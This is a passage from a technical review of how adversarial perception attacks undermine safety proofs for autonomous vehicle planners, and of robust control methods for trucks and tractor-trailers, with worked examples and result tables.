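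Finally, many proofs cover the controller but not the learned parts that feed it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a controller that is provably safe under perfect perception but loses this guarantee when a neural network supplies the observations. In an end-to-end planner, even the safety checks may be learned. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense have separate outputs that predict collisions and departures from the road, but these depend on the same image features as the rest of the planner, so an altered image can corrupt the plan and the check at once.

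### Detecting or cleaning the input

Sahu and colleagues trained a small network to detect attacks by comparing overlapping camera views and consecutive images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking only 0.16 ms per sample. But the test contained the same three kinds of attack as the training data, and the attacker did not know about the detector. Two detectors trained only on normal images missed every image with ghost objects, because these images look too much like clean ones.

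A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.17%, which at 20 images a second would mean about two false alarms a minute. The car also needs a safe way to continue or stop after an alarm, when it can no longer rely on its cameras. Sahu and colleagues leave such a fallback to future work.

Cleaning the input has mixed results. Smoothing the images reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under DERAIL from 44% to 27% but barely changed the rates of the three GTRS planners. Teymoorianfard and colleagues wrote a simple program that corrects the text input to the Alpamayo models. It reduced the share of attacks that changed the model's explanation from 84% to 43%. They note that the program does not address attackers who adapt to it or who alter the images.

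All these measures lower the success rate of known attacks, but they do not restore the guarantee. Restoring it would require a proof that the detector flags, or the cleaning removes, every change large enough to break the 0.3 m bound.

### Independent sensors

With three independent distance sensors, the car can restore the guarantee by using the middle reading. If an attacker controls one sensor and the other two are each within 0.3 m of the truth, the middle reading is also within 0.3 m, because it is either one of the two accurate readings or lies between them. For example, if the true distance is 47.3 m, the accurate readings are 47.1 and 47.5 m, and the false one is 50.3 m, the car uses 47.5 m. Step 1 of the proof therefore holds again, whatever the attacked sensor reports.

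Two sensors are enough to protect against hidden obstacles if either one alone can make the car brake. An attacker who controls one sensor can hide a cyclist from it, but the other still detects the cyclist. However, the attacker can also stop the car at will with a ghost object. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree prevents both attacks, provided that only one sensor is under attack.

Sensors that feed the same neural network give no such guarantee. Blur reduced Transfuser's score to 0.13 even though its laser scanner worked perfectly, because no rule forced the planner to give the scanner's data any particular weight. The assumption that only one sensor is compromised may also be false. Three cameras that look at the same patch may all fail together, so the sensors should work on different physical principles. Even then, heavy fog can impair cameras and laser scanners at the same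 time.

### Bounds computed during the drive

Another way to repair step 1 is to compute the possible perception error for each image. *GUARDIAN* (2026) starts from a limit on how far an attacker can change each pixel. While the vehicle operates, a verification program calculates the range of states that the perception network could output for all images within that limit. The method then widens the range by the network's own error on clean images. If the bounds on the network's output are $\underline x$ and $\overline x$ and its own error is at most $e$, the true state lies in

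$$[\,\underline x-e,\ \overline x+e\,].$$

A safety filter allows a command only if it is safe for every state in this range, even under the worst disturbance. Suppose the car's cameras measure the distance to the queue as 50.3 m, and the program calculates that the network could output anything from 46.9 to 51.2 m. With $e=0.3$ m, the queue may be only $46.9-0.3=46.6$ m away, so the filter limits the speed to 19.3 m/s.

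This restores the guarantee under three conditions. The attack must stay within the pixel limit, which blur and patches exceed. The value of $e$ must be correct, but it usually comes from ordinary test data. The calculated range must be narrow enough to drive with, which is doubtful for large networks. Even then, the range does not cover hidden obstacles, because it describes only a fixed list of state variables.

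Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make a different criticism of pixel limits in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. Many real changes, such as a small shift of the camera, alter thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, which separate limits for each pixel do not capture. They instead calculate which images are possible for each state of the vehicle and use those images in the proof. The method suits natural changes of viewpoint in simple test environments but does not cover an attacker who can alter the image at will.

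*ATOM-CBF* (2025) starts from barrier functions that tolerate a fixed, bounded perception error and aims to make them adapt to measurements unlike the training data. That helps in unfamiliar conditions, but an image that DERAIL has altered by 3% may still resemble the training data.

### A separate checker

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest placing a checker without learned parts between the planner and the car. In principle, the BMW check is already such a checker, and its proof holds for any planner, including a hijacked one. The text attack on Alpamayo doesn't alter the camera input, so a checker that uses the cameras but not the text could still reject the dangerous trajectories. A checker needs only a map and the car's position to catch a plan that leaves the road.

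But the checker needs a source that correctly reports where the obstacles and the road are, which Bouzidi and colleagues call a "reliable geometric oracle". If the checker receives the false distance from the braking example, it repeats step 2 of the proof and approves the same plan. Interfuser's built-in safety controller probably reduced the effect of some attacks, but Interfuser's score still fell to 1.5 under continuous blur.

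A checker therefore restores the guarantee against any failure inside the planner, but not against false information that reaches the checker. Giving the checker its own sensors, with the voting rule described above, would remove most of this weakness. The designer could also reverse the usual default and treat space as occupied until the sensors confirm that it is free. Space would then not count as free just because the sensors missed a cyclist, and an attacker would have to fake a positive measurement of an empty road.

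None of these defences helps against the hostile vehicle in Geng and colleagues' tests, because the sensors detect it correctly. Only planning for a wider range of behaviour from other vehicles helps, but this causes more needless braking and swerving. An attacker who can no longer cause a collision directly may also trigger the fallback. On a motorway, an emergency stop in a moving lane is itself dangerous, particularly with a heavy lorry close behind.

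## Trucks, trailers and high speed

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on the vehicle being able to brake hard or swerve at short notice. A loaded truck cannot brake as hard as a car, can tip over when it swerves, and may pull a trailer that swings out of line.

### The distance a truck needs

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe-distance formula from the BMW check gave 79 m for a rear car that brakes at 4 m/s² behind one that brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear vehicle is a truck that can guarantee only 2.5 m/s², the distance rises to 151 m. The table keeps the other assumptions, including the response time of 0.5 s:

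| Speed | Following distance, braking at 4 m/s² | Following distance, braking at 2.5 m/s² | Stationary queue, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 73 m | 98 m |
| 25 m/s | 58 m | 109 m | 148 m |
| 30 m/s | 79 m | 151 m | 207 m |

A truck whose sensors reach 150 m can therefore drive at about 25 m/s and still stop for a stationary queue. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so cutting speed by 17%, from 30 to 25 m/s, shortens the distance in the last column by 29%.

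The truck also takes almost 13 s to stop from 30 m/s, whereas the planners in this section have horizons of 0.2 to 5 s. Their plans end before the truck could stop, so a guarantee would depend on the invariant set at the end of the plan.

The uncertainty set should also include the truck's load. If the brakes deliver 100 kN regardless of load, a 20-tonne truck slows at 5 m/s² and a 40-tonne truck at 2.5 m/s², so a planner without a load estimate has to use the lower figure.

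A high load also makes the truck easier to tip. A rigid vehicle with track width $t$ and a centre of gravity at height $h$ starts to tip at a sideways acceleration of $gt/(2h)$. If both are 2 m, the limit is 4.9 m/s², and soft suspension lowers it further. The BMW reached 4.8 m/s² when it swerved around the foam pedestrian, so a truck would need a gentler swerve that starts earlier.

### How a trailer jackknifes

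A tractor-trailer jackknifes when the trailer folds towards the tractor. Majd, Parwana and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Accelerated Barrier-Rate Guided MPPI Control for Tractor-Trailer Systems*, use a low-speed model without tyre slip that shows why this happens so easily in reverse. Let $\alpha$ be the hitch angle between the headings of tractor and trailer, $v$ the speed (negative in reverse) and $\delta$ the steering angle. The tractor has wheelbase $\ell_1$, the hitch sits $\ell_h$ behind its rear axle, and the trailer axle is $\ell_2$ behind the hitch. The model then gives

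$$\dot\alpha=\frac{v\tan\delta}{\ell_1}\left(1+\frac{\ell_h}{\ell_2}\cos\alpha\right)-\frac{v}{\ell_2}\sin\alpha.$$

With the wheels straight, only the last term remains. It shrinks the angle when the vehicle drives forward and increases it in reverse. Long trailers are easier to reverse than short ones because the angle grows more slowly. In reverse, a small angle doubles every $0.69\,\ell_2/|v|$ seconds, which at 50 km/h is 0.5 s for a 10 m trailer and 0.14 s for a 2.9 m trailer.

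When a truck reverses with a trailer, steering can stop the hitch angle from growing only up to a critical angle. Majd and colleagues simulate a pickup truck with a boat trailer, for which $\ell_1=3.23$ m, $\ell_2=2.9$ m and $\ell_h=1.15$ m. If its front wheels can turn by 35 degrees, the critical hitch angle is about 52 degrees. Beyond that, the driver has to pull forward to straighten the trailer.

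The critical angle does not depend on speed, because both terms of the equation grow with speed. However, the wheels need time to turn, and the hitch angle grows faster in the meantime at a higher speed. Majd and colleagues therefore lower the permitted angle as speed rises,

$$|\alpha|\le\alpha_{\max}-\kappa\,|v|,$$

and enforce this limit with a control barrier filter.

A tractor-trailer can also jackknife while driving forward, if the tractor's rear tyres lose their sideways grip. Suppose the rear axle can transmit 60 kN in total. If it brakes with 48 kN, the friction circle leaves 36 kN for sideways force, and at 57 kN it leaves only 19 kN. Once the axle slides, the trailer can push the tractor round. Braking as hard as possible, which several earlier systems use as a last resort, may therefore be the wrong fallback for a truck in a bend.

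### A learned model for driving fast in both directions

Tyre forces, suspension and road slope matter at higher speeds but are difficult to measure. *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vehicle dynamics equations with a neural network. The paper tests it only in simulation and does not report the vehicle's mass or dimensions.

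The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons. Its inputs are the last four observations, taken 0.05 s apart, and the commands. The observations include the hitch angle, speeds, yaw rates, steering and throttle. The network predicts how quickly the speeds, yaw rates and actuators will change. The recent history matters because the vehicle's response to earlier commands indicates how much grip it has. The training data came from flat roads with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.0.

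A sampling method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses this model to choose commands. It takes the current plan, adds random changes to make 500 variants, predicts the result of each and averages them, with weights

$$w_i\propto e^{-(S_i-S_{\min})/\lambda},$$

where $S_i$ is the cost of variant $i$, $S_{\min}$ the lowest cost and $\lambda$ a constant. With $\lambda=100$, three variants that cost 1,000, 1,100 and 1,300 get weights of 71%, 26% and 4%. The plans cover 4 s forward and 3.25 s in reverse.

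Chen and colleagues used a simulated race track with four surfaces: dry and flat, partly snowy, sloping, and both snowy and sloping. The target speeds were 80 km/h forward and 30 and 50 km/h in reverse, and each run lasted up to 25 s. On dry, flat asphalt with a reverse target of 50 km/h, the controller averaged 47.2 km/h with the learned model and 22.7 km/h with an analytic tyre model. The root-mean-square hitch angle was 1.75 degrees with the learned model and 6.7 degrees with the analytic one.

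The table adds up the 72 reverse runs of each controller:

| Controller | Completed | Jackknifed | Stalled | Left track or solver failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, learned model | 62 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| MPPI, analytic model | 41 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Linear feedback for steering, separate speed control | 44 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Gradient-based MPC | 31 | 24 | 14 | 3 |
| Contouring MPC | 2 | 16 | 26 | 28 |

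The linear controller completed slightly more runs than MPPI did with the analytic model, but its failures were worse than MPPI's stalls, which do no damage on an empty track. With the learned model, MPPI stalled nine times, eight of them on the surface with both snow and slopes, where it completed only 10 of 18 reverse runs.

Both versions of MPPI completed all 36 forward runs. In a separate comparison on another snowy, sloping stretch of track, the vehicle jackknifed in all three forward runs when the predictor had four observations and completed all three when it had eight. Both predictors used the same controller settings, but the settings and the stretch of track differed from those in the main test. The completion rates are therefore not directly comparable, though they suggest that the perfect forward record depends on the stretch of track and the settings.

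### Why these results do not give a guarantee

Chen and colleagues claim no safety guarantee. They impose the track and hitch limits as penalties of ten million per metre or radian of violation. A plan variant that crosses the track limit by 1 cm adds a penalty of 100,000 at that step, so it gets almost no weight in the average as long as another variant stays within the limits. If all 500 variants break a limit, the controller still averages them.

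The average can also be worse than the variants it combines. If half the weight goes to variants that pass an obstacle on the left and half to variants that pass on the right, the average may go straight into it. The track penalty also depends only on the tractor's centre of mass, so it omits the trailer's sideways offset. With a hitch angle of 15 degrees, the rear of a 10 m trailer is 2.6 m to one side of the tractor's line.

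A tube would need a bound on the model's error. Chen and colleagues measured this error by replaying 5 s of recorded commands without correcting the prediction along the way. In reverse, the learned model's position error was 2 to 4 m and its hitch-angle error was 79 to 101 degrees. Driving forward, the model had a hitch-angle error of 1 to 16 degrees, but its position error reached 10.8 m on snow. Giving the analytic model the true friction did not consistently improve its predictions, so some of its error had other causes.

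A tube also includes feedback, which can prevent an error of 100 degrees. For example, a model of a 10 m trailer reversing at 50 km/h might be wrong by up to 0.2 degrees at every 0.05 s step. Without correction, each step multiplies the existing error by 1.07, and after 3.25 s the linear formula gives more than 250 degrees, so the prediction is useless. If feedback reduces the existing error to 80% of its size at each step, as in the earlier tube example, the error never exceeds $0.2/(1-0.8)=1$ degree.

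The designer would therefore need a bound on the one-step error for every surface and load, and enough steering in reserve for the feedback. The learned model worked on slopes that were not in its training data, which is encouraging but does not bound its error. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the trailer's load to future work.

A trailer also rules out some methods that worked for cars. It adds at least the hitch angle and its rate of change to the state, which makes a grid calculation like the Stanford team's infeasible.

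### Moving unsafe samples before averaging them

Majd and colleagues also use MPPI, but their method changes unsafe samples instead of only penalising them. It imposes the barrier condition as an equation,

$$\dot h=-\gamma\,h,$$

where $h$ is positive outside an obstacle. The rate $\gamma$ is not fixed, and the method samples it along with the commands. For each sample, it then finds the nearest combination of command and rate that satisfies the equation for all obstacles. This has a closed-form solution, so a graphics processor can correct 5,000 samples of 120 steps quickly. Close to an obstacle, a cost term favours rates that make $h$ increase.

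In simulation, the 12 m vehicle had to park in a space 3 m wide between other vehicles, while a pedestrian crossed in front of the space. The trailer is 2.5 m wide, which leaves 0.25 m on each side. The method kept a clearance of at least 0.13 m when parking forwards and 0.06 m when reversing. Standard MPPI hit the neighbouring vehicles in both directions, even with a collision penalty. One update took 9.9 ms on average with eight obstacles.

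A position error of 10 cm could use up the whole clearance when the vehicle is reversing. The method assumes accurate predictions of how pedestrians move, and it treats the limits on steering rate and jerk as soft penalties when it corrects the samples. Majd and colleagues leave formal guarantees and tests on real vehicles to future work.

### Replacing a long horizon with a learned cost

A motorway truck needs a longer view than a parking one, but longer plans take more time to compute. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, keep the plan short and let a neural network estimate the cost of everything that follows it. Their planner minimises

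$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\,\ell(x_i,u_i)+\gamma^N V(x_N).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step, which covers speed, comfort, lane changes and distances to other vehicles, and $\gamma=0.98$ discounts later costs. The terminal cost $V$ comes from a deep Q-network, the kind of network that CARRL protects against false observations. If $V$ were exact and no constraints applied after the plan, planning one step ahead would be enough to find the best action.

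They simulated a 12 m truck on a three-lane motorway with reacting traffic, in 100 episodes of up to 300 s for each planner. Each planning step covers 0.2 s:

| Terminal cost | Look-ahead | Episodes with a collision | Cost per step | Mean speed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 86% | 234,519 | 25.0 m/s | 2.5 ms |
| None | 0.4 s | 0% | 1,769 | 22.2 m/s | 4.3 ms |
| None | 1.0 s | 0% | 754 | 22.6 m/s | 17.5 ms |
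| Learned | 0.2 s | 0% | 1,475 | 21.1 m/s | 29.1 ms |
| Learned | 0.6 s | 0% | 329 | 21.1 m/s | 91.6 ms |
| Learned | 1.0 s | 1% | 1,872 | 21.2 m/s | 176.0 ms |

The learned cost clearly helps when the planner looks only one step ahead, but its advantage over a plain 1 s plan is less certain. The costs vary so much between episodes that the difference between 329 and 754 is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the truck with the learned cost also drove 1.5 m/s slower. The plain planner was five times faster to compute, and neither planner had any collisions.

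The learned cost replaces the invariant set that would normally guarantee recursive feasibility. Hamze and colleagues explain that they cannot guarantee such a set because other vehicles may enter or leave the truck's surroundings after the plan ends. The BMW check obtains an invariant set by assuming that other drivers obey the traffic rules. The truck planner could make the same assumption but would then have to keep the longer distances in the first table.

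The planner limits braking to 2 m/s², so the truck needs 156 m to stop from its reference speed of 25 m/s, but its sensors reach only 150 m. If a stationary queue first came into view at that distance, the truck could not stop in its lane in time, whatever the terminal cost. The simulated traffic had target speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, so the test provides little evidence about this case. The planner also turns its probabilistic safety limit into a penalty, and its truck model omits trailer dynamics.

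### How delay enters the uncertainty set

A truck at 30 m/s travels 3 m during a 100 ms delay, but the delay adds 5.6 m to its 151 m safe distance because the safe-distance formula assumes that the truck may still be accelerating. In reverse at 50 km/h, a small hitch angle grows by 15% in 100 ms with a 10 m trailer and by 61% with a 2.9 m trailer.

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2022), in *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing*, extend tube MPC to allow for three kinds of delay. The steering angle follows its command gradually, so they add the actual angle $\delta_a$ to the state,

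$$\dot\delta_a=K(\delta-\delta_a).$$

The Stanford table left out this delay. The other two delays are the time needed to compute a plan and the time needed to pass its commands to the actuators.

The controller estimates an upper bound on the total delay. It uses the commands already in its buffer to predict where the car will be after that delay, and plans from there. The new commands start at the scheduled moment even if the computer finishes early, so variations in computing time do no harm as long as the total delay stays within the bound.

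This removes the predictable part of the motion. If the controller knows the truck's speed but its acceleration may be wrong by 1 m/s², the position error after 100 ms is 5 mm instead of 3 m. What remains are the disturbances that act during the delay, and they take up part of the tube. For a delay of $s$ steps, the predicted state $\hat x$ and the start of the new plan $z_0$ must satisfy

$$\hat x-z_0\in Z\ominus(W\oplus AW\oplus\dots\oplus A^{s-1}W).$$

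$Z$ is the tube and $W$ is the set of disturbances in one step. The symbol $\oplus$ adds sets, and $\ominus$ shrinks a set by a margin. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the tube had a radius of 0.25 m and each step added a disturbance of up to 0.05 m. If the car cannot correct its position during a delay of two steps, the disturbances can total up to 0.10 m, so the new plan has to start within 0.15 m of the predicted position. With a delay of five steps, the plan has to start exactly at the predicted position, and with a longer delay the condition has no solution.

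Kalaria and colleagues estimate computing time from recent values, using a filter that assumes normally distributed noise. Their bound is therefore probabilistic, and a sudden increase in traffic could make one calculation take much longer than the last. If that happens, the car still has the rest of the old plan in its buffer, but the delay condition no longer covers the next plan.

The simulated tests included racing speeds of up to 180 km/h. When a car ahead braked suddenly, the controller without delay compensation hit it, while the one with compensation steered around it. Another test placed a version of the method behind a neural network that had learned to drive without delays. Without compensation, the car crossed the lane boundary twice and took 38.0 s for a lap, and with compensation it stayed inside and took 36.5 s. These single demonstrations show that delay compensation can help,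 but not how often it would fail.

### Computing a robust plan in time

A shorter delay and better knowledge of the vehicle both leave more room in the tube. The method in *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) addresses both. It plans with an uncertainty set that shrinks along the planned trajectory, because the controller will learn about the vehicle as it drives.

The truck with an unknown load shows the idea. Its mass lies between 15 and 40 tonnes, and slopes and wind can change its acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². If the engine pushes with force $F$ and the truck accelerates at $a$, then

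$$\frac{a-0.1}{F}\le\frac1m\le\frac{a+0.1}{F}.$$

The width of this range is $0.2/F$, whatever the measurement turns out to be. The planner therefore knows before the drive starts how much it is certain to learn, and that pushing harder will teach it more. The table shows the result for a true mass of 20 tonnes, with 100 kN of braking force and no disturbance during the measurement:

| Push | Possible mass | Guaranteed braking | Braking distance from 30 m/s |
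|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 15 to 40 t | 2.5 m/s² | 180 m |
| 10 kN | 16.7 to 25 t | 4.0 m/s² | 113 m |
| 20 kN | 18.2 to 22.2 t | 4.5 m/s² | 100 m |

Srinivasan and colleagues also keep track of how the errors depend on each other. A gust that disturbs the vehicle also disturbs the estimate of its mass, and treating the two errors as independent would make the tube wider than necessary. The calculation consists of many similar matrix operations, which a graphics processor can carry out in parallel. They report these times:

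| System | States | Unknown parameters | Look-ahead | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone in a plane | 6 | 1 | 0.5 s | 5.5 ms |
| Real small drone | 12 | 1 | 0.5 s | 8.2 ms |
| Simulated four-legged robot | 61 | 8 | 0.45 s | 16.1 ms |

Two older methods needed 188 and 887 ms for the first system. The real drone weighed 35 g and ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. It started with a wrong estimate of its thrust and lost height, but recovered after about half a second. It reached its goal in all 15 runs. The robot succeeded in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 24 for a version that did not learn. In that test, the model errors were deliberately set larger than the assumed bounds, so the guarantee did not apply.

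The robot's model has 61 states, far more than a tractor-trailer model needs, so the number of states is no longer the main obstacle for this kind of method. The length of the look-ahead is a bigger one. A truck at 30 m/s covers only 15 m in 0.5 s and needs 13 s to stop, which would take 260 steps of 0.05 s instead of 14. Because the method calculates a response for every pair of an earlier disturbance and a later step, it would have to calculate more than 300 times as many responses. Longer steps would reduce this number, as would a shorter plan that ends in an invariant set. Srinivasan and colleagues state that their method can include such a set, which would give recursive feasibility, but someone would first have to construct one for a truck.

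A guarantee also requires more than a fast median solve time, because a single late plan can matter. One remedy is a solver that can stop at any moment and still return a valid plan. It starts from the unexecuted part of the previous plan, which recursive feasibility keeps valid, and accepts a change only if every constraint still holds. When time runs out, the vehicle uses the best plan so far, which may be slower or less comfortable than the optimum but is safe under the same assumptions. Many standard solvers pass through plans that violate the constraints before they converge, so stopping them early gives no such assurance. MPPI can stop after any number of samples, but its weighted average may still violate a constraint.

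### What truck operators publish

Developers of driverless trucks usually argue for safety through a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. The American developer Aurora published the framework of its safety case in 2021. Its main claims are that the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation, when parts fail, and during foreseeable misuse or unavoidable events. Other claims concern how the company deals with safety problems and whether it is trustworthy.

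The framework is a list of claims and does not state an uncertainty set for the planner. An outsider cannot work out from it how far the truck stays behind other vehicles or why. They would also need to know the braking rate assumed for each load and road surface, the braking assumed for the vehicle ahead, the longest delay from sensor to brake, and the largest hitch angle from which the truck can still recover.
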